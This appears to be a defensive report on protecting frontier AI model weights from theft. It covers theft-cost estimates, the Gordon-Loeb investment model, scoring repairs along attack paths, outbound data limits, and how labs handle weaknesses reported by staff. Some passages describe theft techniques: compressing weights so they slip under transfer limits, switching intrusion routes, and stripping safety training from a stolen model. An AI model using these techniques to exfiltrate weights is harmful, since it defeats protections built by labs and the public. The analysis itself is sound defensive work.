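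These rules might prevent labs from training one model across several distant data centres, because the sites need to exchange large updates to the weights. One speculative alternative in the draft is to carry the updates between sites once a day. A lab that trains at a single site would not have this problem, so the same measure could be much more expensive for one lab than for another.

Isolation might also drive away some of a lab's staff. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, replied that the strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models, since most of a lab's work doesn't require reading the full weights. The draft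 standard also allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the isolated network over encrypted links, though its authors are unsure whether such links can withstand the best state attackers.

### What a theft costs

After a theft, the lab still has its copy of the weights, so the cost of training is a much better measure of what the thief saves than of what the lab loses. The lab's loss comes mainly from a shorter lead over competitors, lower sales, lost trust and legal claims.

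If a rival used a stolen model to take 5 per cent of Anthropic's $81 billion in yearly revenue for six months, Anthropic would lose about $2 billion in sales. The 5 per cent is invented, and the right figure depends on the thief. A state that used the model only for its own intelligence work might take no customers.

TMTPost reports that 11,900 customers each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year. If a tenth of them left after a theft, the company would lose at least $119 million a year, and perhaps much more if the largest left first. But a thief who steals the weights doesn't get customers' files, so many customers might stay. Legal costs could include investigations and claims by investors or by people harmed through use of the stolen model. A listed company that added the fall in its share price to these amounts would be double-counting, because shares fall largely in anticipation of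 the same losses.

Other people could lose much more than the lab. Ladish (2024) reports in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A thief could do the same to a stolen model and use it for hacking or weapons research. RAND cites estimates that NotPetya, destructive software that spread through many organisations, did more than $10 billion in damage. If a stolen model raised the chance of one such attack by five percentage points (an invented figure), that alone would add $500 million to the expected loss to others.

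Military advantage is harder to price. Ladish compares stolen weights with the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost the United States more than $50 billion. China stole many of the designs and built a similar aircraft. But the $50 billion is what the United States spent, and the designs' military value to China could be much lower or higher.

A theft could also speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Ladish argues that people willing to steal a model are less likely to take the original developer's precautions and may rush to make it more capable. The developer, having lost its lead, may then feel pressure to shorten its own safety tests. No one can reliably estimate the harm from a faster race, but leaving it out treats it as zero. A lab can record a wide range for the loss to others and keep it separate from its own loss, the only one that directly affects its profits.

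### Allowing for age

The harm from a theft also depends on when it happens, because stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. A lab can allow for this with a half-life *h*, the time in which the loss from a theft falls by half. If stealing a model today would cause a loss of *D*₀, stealing the same model after a time *s* would cause a loss of:

*D*(*s*) = *D*₀ × 2^(−*s*/*h*)

Better methods took about eight months to halve a model's computing needs, which is one guide to the half-life. The amount a thief saves by stealing a model instead of training an equivalent one should fall at least that fast. With a half-life of eight months, a theft that would cause a loss of $1 billion today would cause a loss of $500 million in eight months and about $350 million in a year. The average loss over the year is about $620 million, so a 10 per cent chance of theft, spread evenly over the year,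 gives an expected loss of $62 million instead of $100 million.

This adjustment suits a repair that protects only one model, such as extra guards for an old backup. It would undervalue a repair that also protects the model's successors, because the lab will always have a recent model that attackers could steal. For such repairs, the lab should use the value of the weights it expects to hold each year, and that value may well rise.

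The loss to others may also fall more slowly than the lab's own, so the two losses need separate half-lives. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after customers have moved on to a better one. Its danger decreases only as defences improve or as equally capable models become available to everyone.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. Let *t* be the probability that someone attacks, *v* the probability that an attack succeeds without new spending, and λ the resulting loss. Writing *L* for *t*λ, the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends *z*, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is:

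[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before. The company should keep spending until one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. They examined two broad families of functions for *S*, in which α and β describe how effective the spending is:

- *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β
- *v*^(α*z* + 1)

For both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss. With a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, the expected loss is $100 million and the spending limit is $36.8 million.

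The second family shows where the ceiling comes from. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining probability, so *S* equals *v* × *e*^(−*az*), where *a* is −α ln *v*. The best amount to spend is then ln(*avL*)/*a*, provided *avL* is greater than 1. Dividing this by the expected loss gives ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* is *avL*. This fraction reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *x* equals *e*.

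Most repairs are either more or less effective than this, so the best amount to spend is usually below the ceiling. The table applies the second family to the same 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion.

| Spending needed to halve the chance of theft | Best total spend | Chance of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $6.1 million | 0.14% |
| $10 million | $27.9 million | 1.4% |
| $25.5 million | $36.8 million | 3.7% |
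| $100 million | Nothing | 10% |

A small sum removes nearly all the risk when security is cheap, but when security is very expensive, even the first dollar spent on it prevents less than a dollar of loss.

For the same reason, Gordon and Loeb found that a company may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information than the most vulnerable. In the second family, spending achieves very little when an attack is almost certain to succeed. But they assume that a company can't reduce the threat or the amount at stake, whereas a lab can often delete a copy of the weights that it can't protect.

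The 37 per cent ceiling doesn't always hold. Willemson's 2006 paper *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a function that satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but makes it worth spending up to 50 per cent of the expected loss. He started from threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed sum *b*, so that the remaining probability is *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* until the spending *z* reaches *b*, and zero after that. When he relaxed one condition on the function's smoothness, the best spend could come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

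A repair that works completely or not at all illustrates Willemson's second result. If spending $90 million would eliminate a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, and spending any less would achieve nothing, the lab gains $10 million on average by making the repair. Many repairs to weight security are roughly like this, since a partly isolated network, for example, gives little protection.

*The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reviews other exceptions to the 37 per cent limit. Hausken found in 2006 that the best spend could exceed 37 per cent of the expected loss for several functions in which extra spending doesn't always bring diminishing returns. Farrow and Szanton concluded in 2016 that only evidence could show which function is right. There is hardly any such evidence for weight security.

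The ceiling also depends on how attackers behave. Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends their model to clustered attacks, and *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. In the 2022 model, Gordon and Loeb's formula usually gives too low a spending figure, and a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. A spy choosing between labs probably resembles this attacker more than a fixed threat.

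Krutilla and colleagues point out that security equipment and skills last for years, while the original model covers a single period. The yearly cost of a lasting repair is its price multiplied by the sum of its depreciation rate and the return the lab could earn elsewhere. In an invented example, a $10 million system loses 20 per cent of its value each year, and the lab could earn 10 per cent on other investments. The system then costs $3 million a year and is worth buying if it reduces the yearly expected loss by more than that. Comparing the full $10 million with one year's benefit would make long-lasting repairs look too expensive.

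In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include losses to other people. For society, the ceiling on security spending is then 37 per cent of everyone's expected loss. That is more than the company's own expected loss if the harm to others is more than 172 per cent of the harm to the company. If a theft has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $5 billion, the total expected loss is $600 million. The ceiling rises from $36.8 million to about $221 million, more than twice the lab's own expected loss of $100 million.

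Even this ceiling may be too low for the most dangerous models. Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, because it treats a small chance of disaster as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. The 37 per cent rule is still a useful check on ordinary commercial losses. The estimated chance of theft through the supplier's monitoring tool in the previous section averaged 2.6 per cent a year. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion, the ceiling is about $10 million a year. Anyone who proposes to spend $50 million on that weakness should have to explain what the model leaves out.

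### Estimates for SL4 and SL5

RAND describes what SL4 requires but doesn't price it. A lab needs four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. It also has to build its most important protections into hardware, which may mean changing its data centre setup. RAND expected labs to sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience than at SL3.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo proposed a national SL5 programme that would start with small pilot sites, then build full-scale facilities that the government would own and run with private companies. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, called for government and industry to work together.

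| Date | Source | Time | Cost or help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Perhaps five years of research and development | About a third of an AI company's budget, and heavy government involvement |
| May 2024 | RAND | Years for some measures; SL5 "currently not possible" | Probably help from the national security community |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Ability to adopt SL5 within three years | Coordination between industry and government |
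| 2025 | Nevo | A programme of two to three years | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities |
| March 2026 | Thiergart and colleagues | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then switched on within six months | Possibly government help with vetting staff |

Ladish took the five years from RAND's interim report and said his budget figure was only a guess. Budgets have grown enormously since. A third of the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030 would be about $150 billion, probably several times Nevo's figure, though Nevo's estimate is for buildings and Ladish's is for securing a whole company. The cost probably won't rise in proportion to a lab's budget, however, because a lab doesn't need to protect every computer at SL5.

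The case for government help is that governments can do things that companies can't easily do. Ladish pointed out that a private red team can't legally plant spies or threaten people, as a foreign state might, so a lab can't find out by itself whether its defences would hold. Employment law also limits how thoroughly companies can vet applicants. But the NSA and the FBI have been hacked themselves, and many of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies. Ladish also feared giving a government sole control of such a powerful technology, and so favoured a partnership.

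The Task Force separates the cost of preparing for SL5 from the cost of operating at that level. Buildings and special hardware take years, so a lab has to pay for them early. It can put off most of the lost productivity until it decides to operate at SL5. Chips are a particular problem because their makers need years to add security features, and a lab can't influence a design that is already finished.

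The preparations may still come too late. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most for a lab close to fully automating its AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. RAND normally advises labs to bring one level's controls to maturity before investing in the next. But it says a lab that needs to reach several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones.

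## Putting the weaknesses in order

Once a lab has estimated probabilities, losses and repair costs, it can give every possible repair a score. If a repair lowers the yearly chance of theft from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a theft would cost *L*, and the repair costs *c* a year, then:

score = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* / *c*

A repair's score is the expected loss it avoids per dollar spent. For example, a $200,000 repair that lowers the chance of a $1 billion theft from 3 to 2 per cent avoids $10 million of expected loss, so it scores 50. A repair that scores above 1 avoids more expected loss than it costs. The lab makes the highest-scoring repair first and works down the list until the money runs out or the scores fall below 1.

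A lab that also counts other people's losses needs a second score. If the total harm from a theft would be six times the lab's own losses, a repair that scores 0.5 on the lab's losses would score 3 on total harm.

The two probabilities are the difficult part, because each is the chance that somebody steals the weights, and a team can't work that out by looking at one weakness at a time.

### Scoring over attack paths

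Suppose a lab has three weaknesses that could let an attacker read the weights, and a fourth that would help the attacker get a copy out. A theft would cost the lab $1 billion. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Weakness | Chance now | Chance after repair | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many staff with access | 4% | 1% | $2.0 million |
| An unpatched gateway | 10% | 1% | $0.1 million |
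| Stolen logins | 6% | 1% | $0.4 million |
| No limit on outbound data | 50% | 5% | $3.0 million |

The percentage for staff access, the gateway and the logins is the yearly chance that an attacker gains read access by that route. The percentage for outbound data is the chance that someone who already has read access gets a copy out.

If the three routes are independent, the chance that none of them works in a given year is 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.94, or about 81 per cent. The yearly chance of theft is therefore:

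(1 − 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.94) × 0.5 = 9.4 per cent

The expected loss is about $94 million a year. Adding the missing data limit cuts the chance of theft from 9.4 to 0.9 per cent, more than any other single repair, because every path to theft relies on its absence. A team that scored each weakness by its chance of causing a theft by itself would have given this one a zero, because it doesn't let anyone in.

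The scores also change as the lab makes repairs:

| Repair | Score if made first | After the gateway | After the gateway and logins | After the gateway, logins and data limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 406 | | | |
| Logins | 54 | 59 | | |
| Data limit | 28 | 16 | 9 | |
| Staff access | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |

The data limit loses two-thirds of its value once the gateway and logins are secure, because fewer attackers get far enough for it to matter. Securing the logins becomes slightly more valuable after the lab patches the gateway, because it then also prevents thefts in years when attackers would have got in both ways. Reducing staff access is well worth its cost at first, but it costs more than it saves once the lab has made the other three repairs.

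If the lab scored each repair once and added up the benefits, the total would be $159 million of avoided loss a year, more than the $94 million it stands to lose. It should therefore recompute the scores after every repair. A short program or a spreadsheet can do this if each inventory entry records the paths it lies on.

Some evidence from real breaches suggests that repairs shared by many attack paths work well. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes an analysis of 70 breaches, in which three general controls could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65 per cent: hardware-backed logins, a rule that only approved programs may run, and a default block on outgoing connections. The true share is probably lower, because it is easier to see afterwards what would have stopped a breach than to stop one. But these controls do not require defenders to know which flaw an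 attacker will use, which is useful when AI is finding new flaws so quickly.

### When the highest scores are the wrong choice

Suppose the lab has $3.0 million to spend. If it follows the scores, it patches the gateway and secures the logins for $0.5 million. The remaining $2.5 million won't pay for the data limit, so it reduces staff access instead, which brings its total spending to $2.5 million and the chance of theft to 1.5 per cent. If it had spent the whole $3.0 million on the data limit, the chance would be 0.9 per cent, even with the other three weaknesses untouched.

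Choosing repairs on a fixed budget is an example of what mathematicians call the knapsack problem. A hiker wants to pack the most valuable load into a bag that holds a fixed weight. The budget corresponds to the bag's weight limit, the cost of a repair to an item's weight, and the loss it avoids to the item's value. Taking whatever has the most value per kilogram works for flour and rice, because the hiker can fill the last gap with part of a sack. It can fail for a tent and a stove, because small items may use up the capacity that a large one needed. Repairs are harder to choose than camping gear because the value of each one depends on which others are made.

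A lab with a short list of repairs can check every combination. Four repairs have 16 combinations, and 20 have about a million, which a computer can check in moments. Forty have about a trillion, so a lab with a long list needs optimisation software or a shortcut. One shortcut is to compare the repairs the lab would buy by following the scores with the best single repair it can afford, and take the better option. In the standard knapsack problem, where values add up, this achieves at least half the best possible total value. That guarantee doesn't extend to repairs that affect one another, but the shortcut finds the right answer in this example.

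The best purchases at different budgets are:

| Budget | Best repairs | Chance of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | Gateway | 5.3% |
| $0.5 million | Gateway, logins | 3.0% |
| $2.5 million | Gateway, logins, staff access | 1.5% |
| $3.0 million | Data limit | 0.9% |
| $3.1 million | Data limit, gateway | 0.5% |
| $3.5 million | Data limit, gateway, logins | 0.3% |
| $5.5 million | All four | 0.15% |

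The table is also a good argument for a larger budget. Raising the budget from $3.0 million to $3.1 million would let the lab patch the gateway as well, rather than leave it open for a year, and would avoid another $4.1 million of expected loss. At $3.5 million, the scores and the best combination no longer conflict.

The choice at $3.0 million is also uncertain because it depends on the estimate that the data limit would leave a 5 per cent chance of getting a copy out. If the chance were 8 per cent, the three smaller repairs would be about as good, and above 8 per cent they would be better. Few labs could tell 5 per cent from 8 per cent in advance. When two combinations are this close, the lab should prefer the one it can finish sooner, since a data limit that takes a year to install gives no protection during that year.

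### Attackers who change route

An attacker who finds the gateway patched may steal logins instead, a possibility the example has so far left out. If this raises the chance of access through stolen logins from 6 to 10 per cent, patching the gateway lowers the chance of theft by only 2.2 percentage points instead of 4.1, and the patch's score falls from 406 to 216.

The gateway still comes first because it is so cheap to fix. The main change is to the next repair, securing the logins, which now scores 107 instead of 59 because attackers would prefer that route once the gateway is fixed. A lab that patched the gateway but put off the logins until next year would get about half the benefit it had expected.

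Whether an attacker switches to another route after a repair depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who scans thousands of companies for the same flaw will usually move on to another company, but an intelligence service that wants this lab's weights will look for another way in. It is therefore reasonable to assume that OC1 and OC2 attackers will switch routes little, while against OC4 and OC5 attackers, repairing one route may achieve very little until the others are closed too. A lab can get some idea of the effect by asking its red team to repeat an exercise after a repair. If the team reaches the same copy of the weights by another route a day later, the repair delayed it by about a day.

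Attackers can't avoid a limit on outgoing data by changing how they get in, because they still have to take a copy out. They can, however, carry the copy out on a storage device, so the limit's score should depend on how well the lab controls its equipment and searches its data centres.

### Limits on outbound data

Labs have begun to use limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the company's limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls, many of which followed established practice elsewhere. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be so low that even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also said that setting the limits had a more immediate benefit, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems,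 which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

A software limit can fail if the attacker takes over the machine that enforces it. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for limits enforced by hardware. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does the same, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the attempt. They assume that a model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the boundary, and say that a lab for which this isn't true needs other controls. The lab can reduce legitimate traffic by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the boundary, combining results before sending them, and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

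Serving customers is harder, because a popular model sends out a lot of text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever route they used. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so a lab that compresses its models' answers can set a tighter limit without cutting customers off. The paper also suggests having the most capable model give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

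Weights can also be compressed, however. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) made a small model's weights sixteen times smaller with little loss of performance, assuming a thief would do some further training to restore them. They found signs that larger models might compress even better. A limit based on the size of the original files may therefore be far too loose.

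Smaller files can make a transfer limit much less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab's monitoring has a 10 per cent chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. A thief would have about a 5 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed if the transfer took 28 days, which for a 2-terabyte model means a limit of about 0.8 megabytes a second. If the files were sixteen times smaller, the thief would need less than two days and would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. To restore the intended protection, the lab would have to lower the limit to about 50 kilobytes a second, or roughly 8,000 words of uncompressed English a second. That might be enough for an unreleased model used by a few hundred researchers but not for one with millions of customers.

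This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits were practical. The limits work best for models that send out the least data, which often include the lab's newest and most valuable ones.

A limit also doesn't distinguish legitimate traffic from stolen data hidden inside it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking outgoing traffic as well as limiting it, and letting a message leave only if it answers an incoming request. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving other software access to a model only through a narrow interface and putting the lab's defences against exfiltration there.

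Anthropic has built a prototype of such a check. According to an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the prototype runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company also began digitally signing all model outputs sent internally. So far the signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault, which suggests that they can detect altered outputs but is little evidence of how well they would work against a thief.

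### Coloured risk matrices

Many organisations don't calculate scores. They place each risk on a grid, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and colour the cells green, amber or red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that these risk matrices were popular for purposes as varied as terrorism analysis and highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

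Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Suppose a matrix counts a probability from 1 to 10 per cent as low and from 10 to 50 per cent as medium, and a loss from $100 million to $1 billion as high. A 9 per cent chance of losing $900 million has a low probability and a high loss, so it might be rated amber. An 11 per cent chance of losing $110 million has a medium probability and a high loss, so it might be rated red, even though its expected loss is about $12 million and the amber risk's is $81 million.

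Cox found that a typical risk matrix could correctly compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the rarest risks are also the most severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. This is a particular problem for weight security, because the most harmful thefts are probably also the rarest.

Better design only partly solves the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof that a matrix can agree with the underlying numbers only if its colours follow certain rules. Under these rules, no cell in the lowest-likelihood column can be red, because that column includes probabilities close to zero, for which the expected loss is tiny however bad the event would be. A lab must therefore choose between never marking a rare but catastrophic theft as red and putting some trivial risks at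 the top of its list.

Matrices are even less suited to ranking repairs, because they leave out what the repairs cost. In the worked example, every theft costs $1 billion, so the gateway and the stolen logins would probably share a cell. Yet a dollar spent on fixing the gateway avoids more than seven times as much loss as a dollar spent on the logins. The missing data limit would have no obvious cell, since it only matters in combination with other weaknesses.

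Defenders of risk matrices reasonably point out that a matrix is quick to fill in, keeps a workshop on topic, and lets a board see 50 risks on a page. Discussing where a risk belongs may also be more useful than the colour it ends up with. An experienced team will notice an absurd rating and change it, so studying the grid alone may make matrices look worse than they are in practice.

But if the team has to correct the matrix using its own judgement, the ranking comes from that judgement. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the matrix with fully quantitative estimates that use ranges and probability distributions. That is too much work for every entry in a long inventory. A lab could use a quick rating to decide which entries need a full estimate, calculate scores for those, and add colours only when it presents the results. It should still check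 some of the low-rated entries for weaknesses that would be dangerous in combination.

### Building to a level instead

A more serious alternative is to stop ranking weaknesses and implement every measure in one of RAND's security levels. The best argument for this is that a thief needs only one weakness, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

The path left open to an attacker may be outside the lab. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights are no more secure than the companies that supply the computers. Anthropic requires these partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. A security level applies everywhere the weights are held, but a ranked list limited to the lab's own systems would leave the partners out.

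The arithmetic also favours levels when the attacker is persistent. Suppose an intelligence service has a 90 per cent chance of getting in through each of the three routes in the worked example, and that the repairs would still lower each chance to 1 per cent. Without a data limit, the chance of theft changes like this:

| Repairs made | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Gateway | 49.5% |
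| Gateway, logins | 45.1% |
| Gateway, logins, staff access | 1.5% |

The first repair a lab makes hardly helps, while the last prevents nearly all the thefts. A lab that could afford only the two cheapest repairs would still face an almost even chance of losing its weights. Scoring repairs one at a time is misleading because the score depends on the order in which the lab considers them. Reducing staff access, for example, scores only about 2 if considered first but 218 if considered last. Repairs that only work together need a joint score, and a security level is in effect a large set of such repairs.

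Expert opinion is another reason to trust the security levels more than a ranking of individual measures. RAND found that experts agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which of those measures contribute most to security.

Ranking can also lead a lab to neglect slow projects. A building that will be ready in 2029 prevents no thefts in 2027, so it will always come last on a list scored on next year's losses. The lab can correct the scores by counting the losses a project will prevent in later years, but then it has to estimate the value of models it hasn't yet designed.

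The order of repairs matters because no lab can build a whole security level at once, and attackers don't wait for the work to finish. Against criminals who try only one route, every repair reduces the risk, and if a gateway is cheap to repair, fixing it this week is better than fixing it as part of a two-year programme.

A general standard can't account for a particular lab's weaknesses either. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that an overly prescriptive framework may distract an organisation from its specific needs. No benchmark from 2024 would cover the supplier's tool that could read checkpoint backups in the earlier example, so a lab could complete every item in SL3 and still leave a path like that open.

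Anthropic has had to choose between making many small security improvements and building isolated research networks. Its roadmap says that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and that the company must therefore get many small things right. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of its list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it moved people to this list from the isolated networks project and postponed that project's first deadline from 15 May to 30 September. The company judged that the smaller improvements would do more for safety, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

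By October the project had produced a prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security, mostly to test how much the security would reduce productivity. Anthropic had put less effort into physical security to match. It had begun adding the necessary controls to its working systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The delay therefore seems to have been modest, and the decision looks sensible for a company that reviewers had placed around SL3.

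But the target doesn't fit the reasoning behind it. If security depends on the weakest link, completing most of a list may still leave an attacker a complete path to the weights. The percentage completed doesn't show whether the unfinished items lie on such a path.

The two methods work best together. The lab chooses a security level based on the attackers it needs to stop, sets a deadline for reaching it, and uses scores to order the work. It adds to the list any weaknesses the level leaves out. If it has to drop an item, it first checks which attack paths will stay open.

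### Comparison with RAND's urgent recommendations

RAND (2024) named eight measures that frontier labs should treat as urgent:

- write a security plan around the theft of weights
- move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- make it harder to copy the weights through the interfaces that use them
- set up programmes against insider threats
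- build several layers of defence, in case one fails
- hire advanced outside red teams
- adopt confidential computing, which keeps weights protected while a chip is using them

RAND thought labs could complete most of these within about a year, but that no lab had yet done so comprehensively. It considered confidential computing the hardest. That still seems right, because Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial AI chips fell short of what SL5 requires. For example, some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attacks.

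The order in the worked example is very different. Patching the gateway and securing the logins come first. Neither is on RAND's list, because RAND listed measures that labs had not yet fully adopted, and software updates and hardware login keys were already part of SL2. The two rankings also differ on the other two repairs. RAND treats reducing access as urgent and puts physical bandwidth limits among measures that might take five years or so. In the example, the data limit does far more good than reducing access, which eventually isn't worth its cost.

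The difference is partly due to timing, because RAND was recommending what labs could do soon, while the example ignores how long each repair takes. Anthropic had a preliminary limit working a year after RAND's report, but it relied on software controls that the company was still adjusting, which fell far short of the physical limits RAND had in mind.

The example also undervalues reducing access, because when fewer employees can read the weights, there are fewer logins worth stealing. If reducing access also cut the chance of access through stolen logins from 6 to 3 per cent, its initial score would rise from 6 to 13. More importantly, the example assumes that the data limit stops an employee as effectively as it stops an outside hacker. An employee who can enter the data centre might carry the weights out instead. If the limit did nothing against thefts by staff, reducing access would score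 about 7.5 after the other three repairs, instead of 0.7. The lab would then have wrongly rejected a repair that avoids expected losses of more than seven times its cost.

Some of RAND's recommendations, such as a plan or a red team, have no direct score because they don't close any path. They are useful because they help the lab make better decisions. Suppose the lab with $3.0 million thinks its data limit is equally likely to leave a 5 or a 15 per cent chance of getting a copy out. Without more information, it should buy the three smaller repairs, which leave an expected loss of $14.9 million. If a red team could find out which figure was right, the lab would buy the limit only if the chance was 5 per cent, and its average expected loss would fall to $12.1 million. A $50,000 test would therefore score about 55, roughly the same as securing the logins.

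## Getting the repairs made, including those staff ask for

In April 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which includes a former OpenAI researcher's account of two weaknesses that together would have let an employee steal the company's best model. The first could give users access to that model's weights. Red teamers found the second, which in the researcher's judgement would have let any employee copy weights off the lab's servers undetected. Staff recorded the second weakness in internal documents and Slack channels. According to the report, security teams and management knew of both weaknesses but left them unaddressed for months. When the researcher spoke to Harris and Harris, he still didn't know whether anyone had fixed them.

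An OpenAI spokesperson said that it wasn't entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated and don't reflect the current state of our security practices" (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, TIME).

Outsiders can't check the story. It comes from one anonymous former employee, and Harris and Harris redacted the technical details, even in the copy TIME saw before publication. OpenAI's reply doesn't show whether the story is true, because the claims would also be outdated if the company had made the repairs after months of delay.

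Harris and Harris thought that if news of the weaknesses had reached them, adversaries such as China probably knew too. That is a guess, since someone who talks to researchers about security may never talk to a spy. But describing a weakness in Slack does increase the number of people who might learn of it, as the 2023 breach of OpenAI's staff forum suggests.

### Why reports stall

Long delays are common even when the problem is public and a fix or workaround exists. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose to 43 days. CISA officials quoted these Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

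A weakness that staff find inside a lab is easier to neglect, because no supplier sends a fix and no government sets a deadline for repairing it. If someone posts it in Slack, many people may read the message without anyone taking responsibility for the repair. For example, the red team may have finished its exercise, while the engineers who run the server think the security team is dealing with the problem and the security team is waiting for the engineers.

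Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people read the message and each has a 5 per cent chance of taking the problem on. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If each person's chance falls to 1 per cent because they all assume somebody else will act, the combined chance falls to 33 per cent. One named owner who follows up nine times out of ten is more reliable than the group in either case.

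Even a conscientious owner will keep putting off a repair that has no deadline, because their other work usually has one. For example, people notice when a model release misses its date, but not when a permission stays too broad for another month.

The security team often can't force other teams to make a repair. It can ask researchers to pause a training run, but they bear the cost of the pause and may have the authority to refuse. A lab can give the head of security a limited power to stop work, for example to disconnect a system for 48 hours while an executive decides what to do. A longer stop could cost tens of millions of dollars, so a lab can reasonably reserve that decision for someone responsible for both research and security.

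### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In an investigation that ended in early 2024, insiders told Harris and Harris that executives at some top labs were shutting down their own researchers' calls for better security. The best-known dispute of this kind involved Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI.

After the 2023 breach, Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. The company told the New York Times that the dismissal was unrelated to the memo, and The Information reported that he was fired over an alleged leak to journalists (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*).

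Aschenbrenner gave a different account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said OpenAI had formally warned him for sharing the memo with board members, and later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and a company can have more than one reason for firing someone. Colleagues deciding whether to report a weakness can't tell either, and some will keep quiet if they suspect that someone was fired over a memo to the board.

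A lab can reduce this problem by writing down whom staff may tell about a weakness, including members of the board, and promising not to punish anyone for telling them in good faith. The promise would not cover sending secrets to outsiders. If managers want to discipline someone who has recently reported a weakness, a person outside their chain of command should review the case first. The review takes time and may occasionally protect a poor employee, but it gives other staff a reason to believe the promise.

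### From a report to an owner

Staff need a private channel for reporting weaknesses to the few people who hold the full list. This keeps the details out of Slack, and those people can see whether a reported weakness completes an attack path that the reporter doesn't know about.

An employee who reports a weakness should get an acknowledgement within a working day, with the name of the person handling the report. Many labs already promise something similar to outside researchers, and employees deserve at least as much. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, commits the company to take outsiders' good-faith reports seriously and evaluate them promptly.

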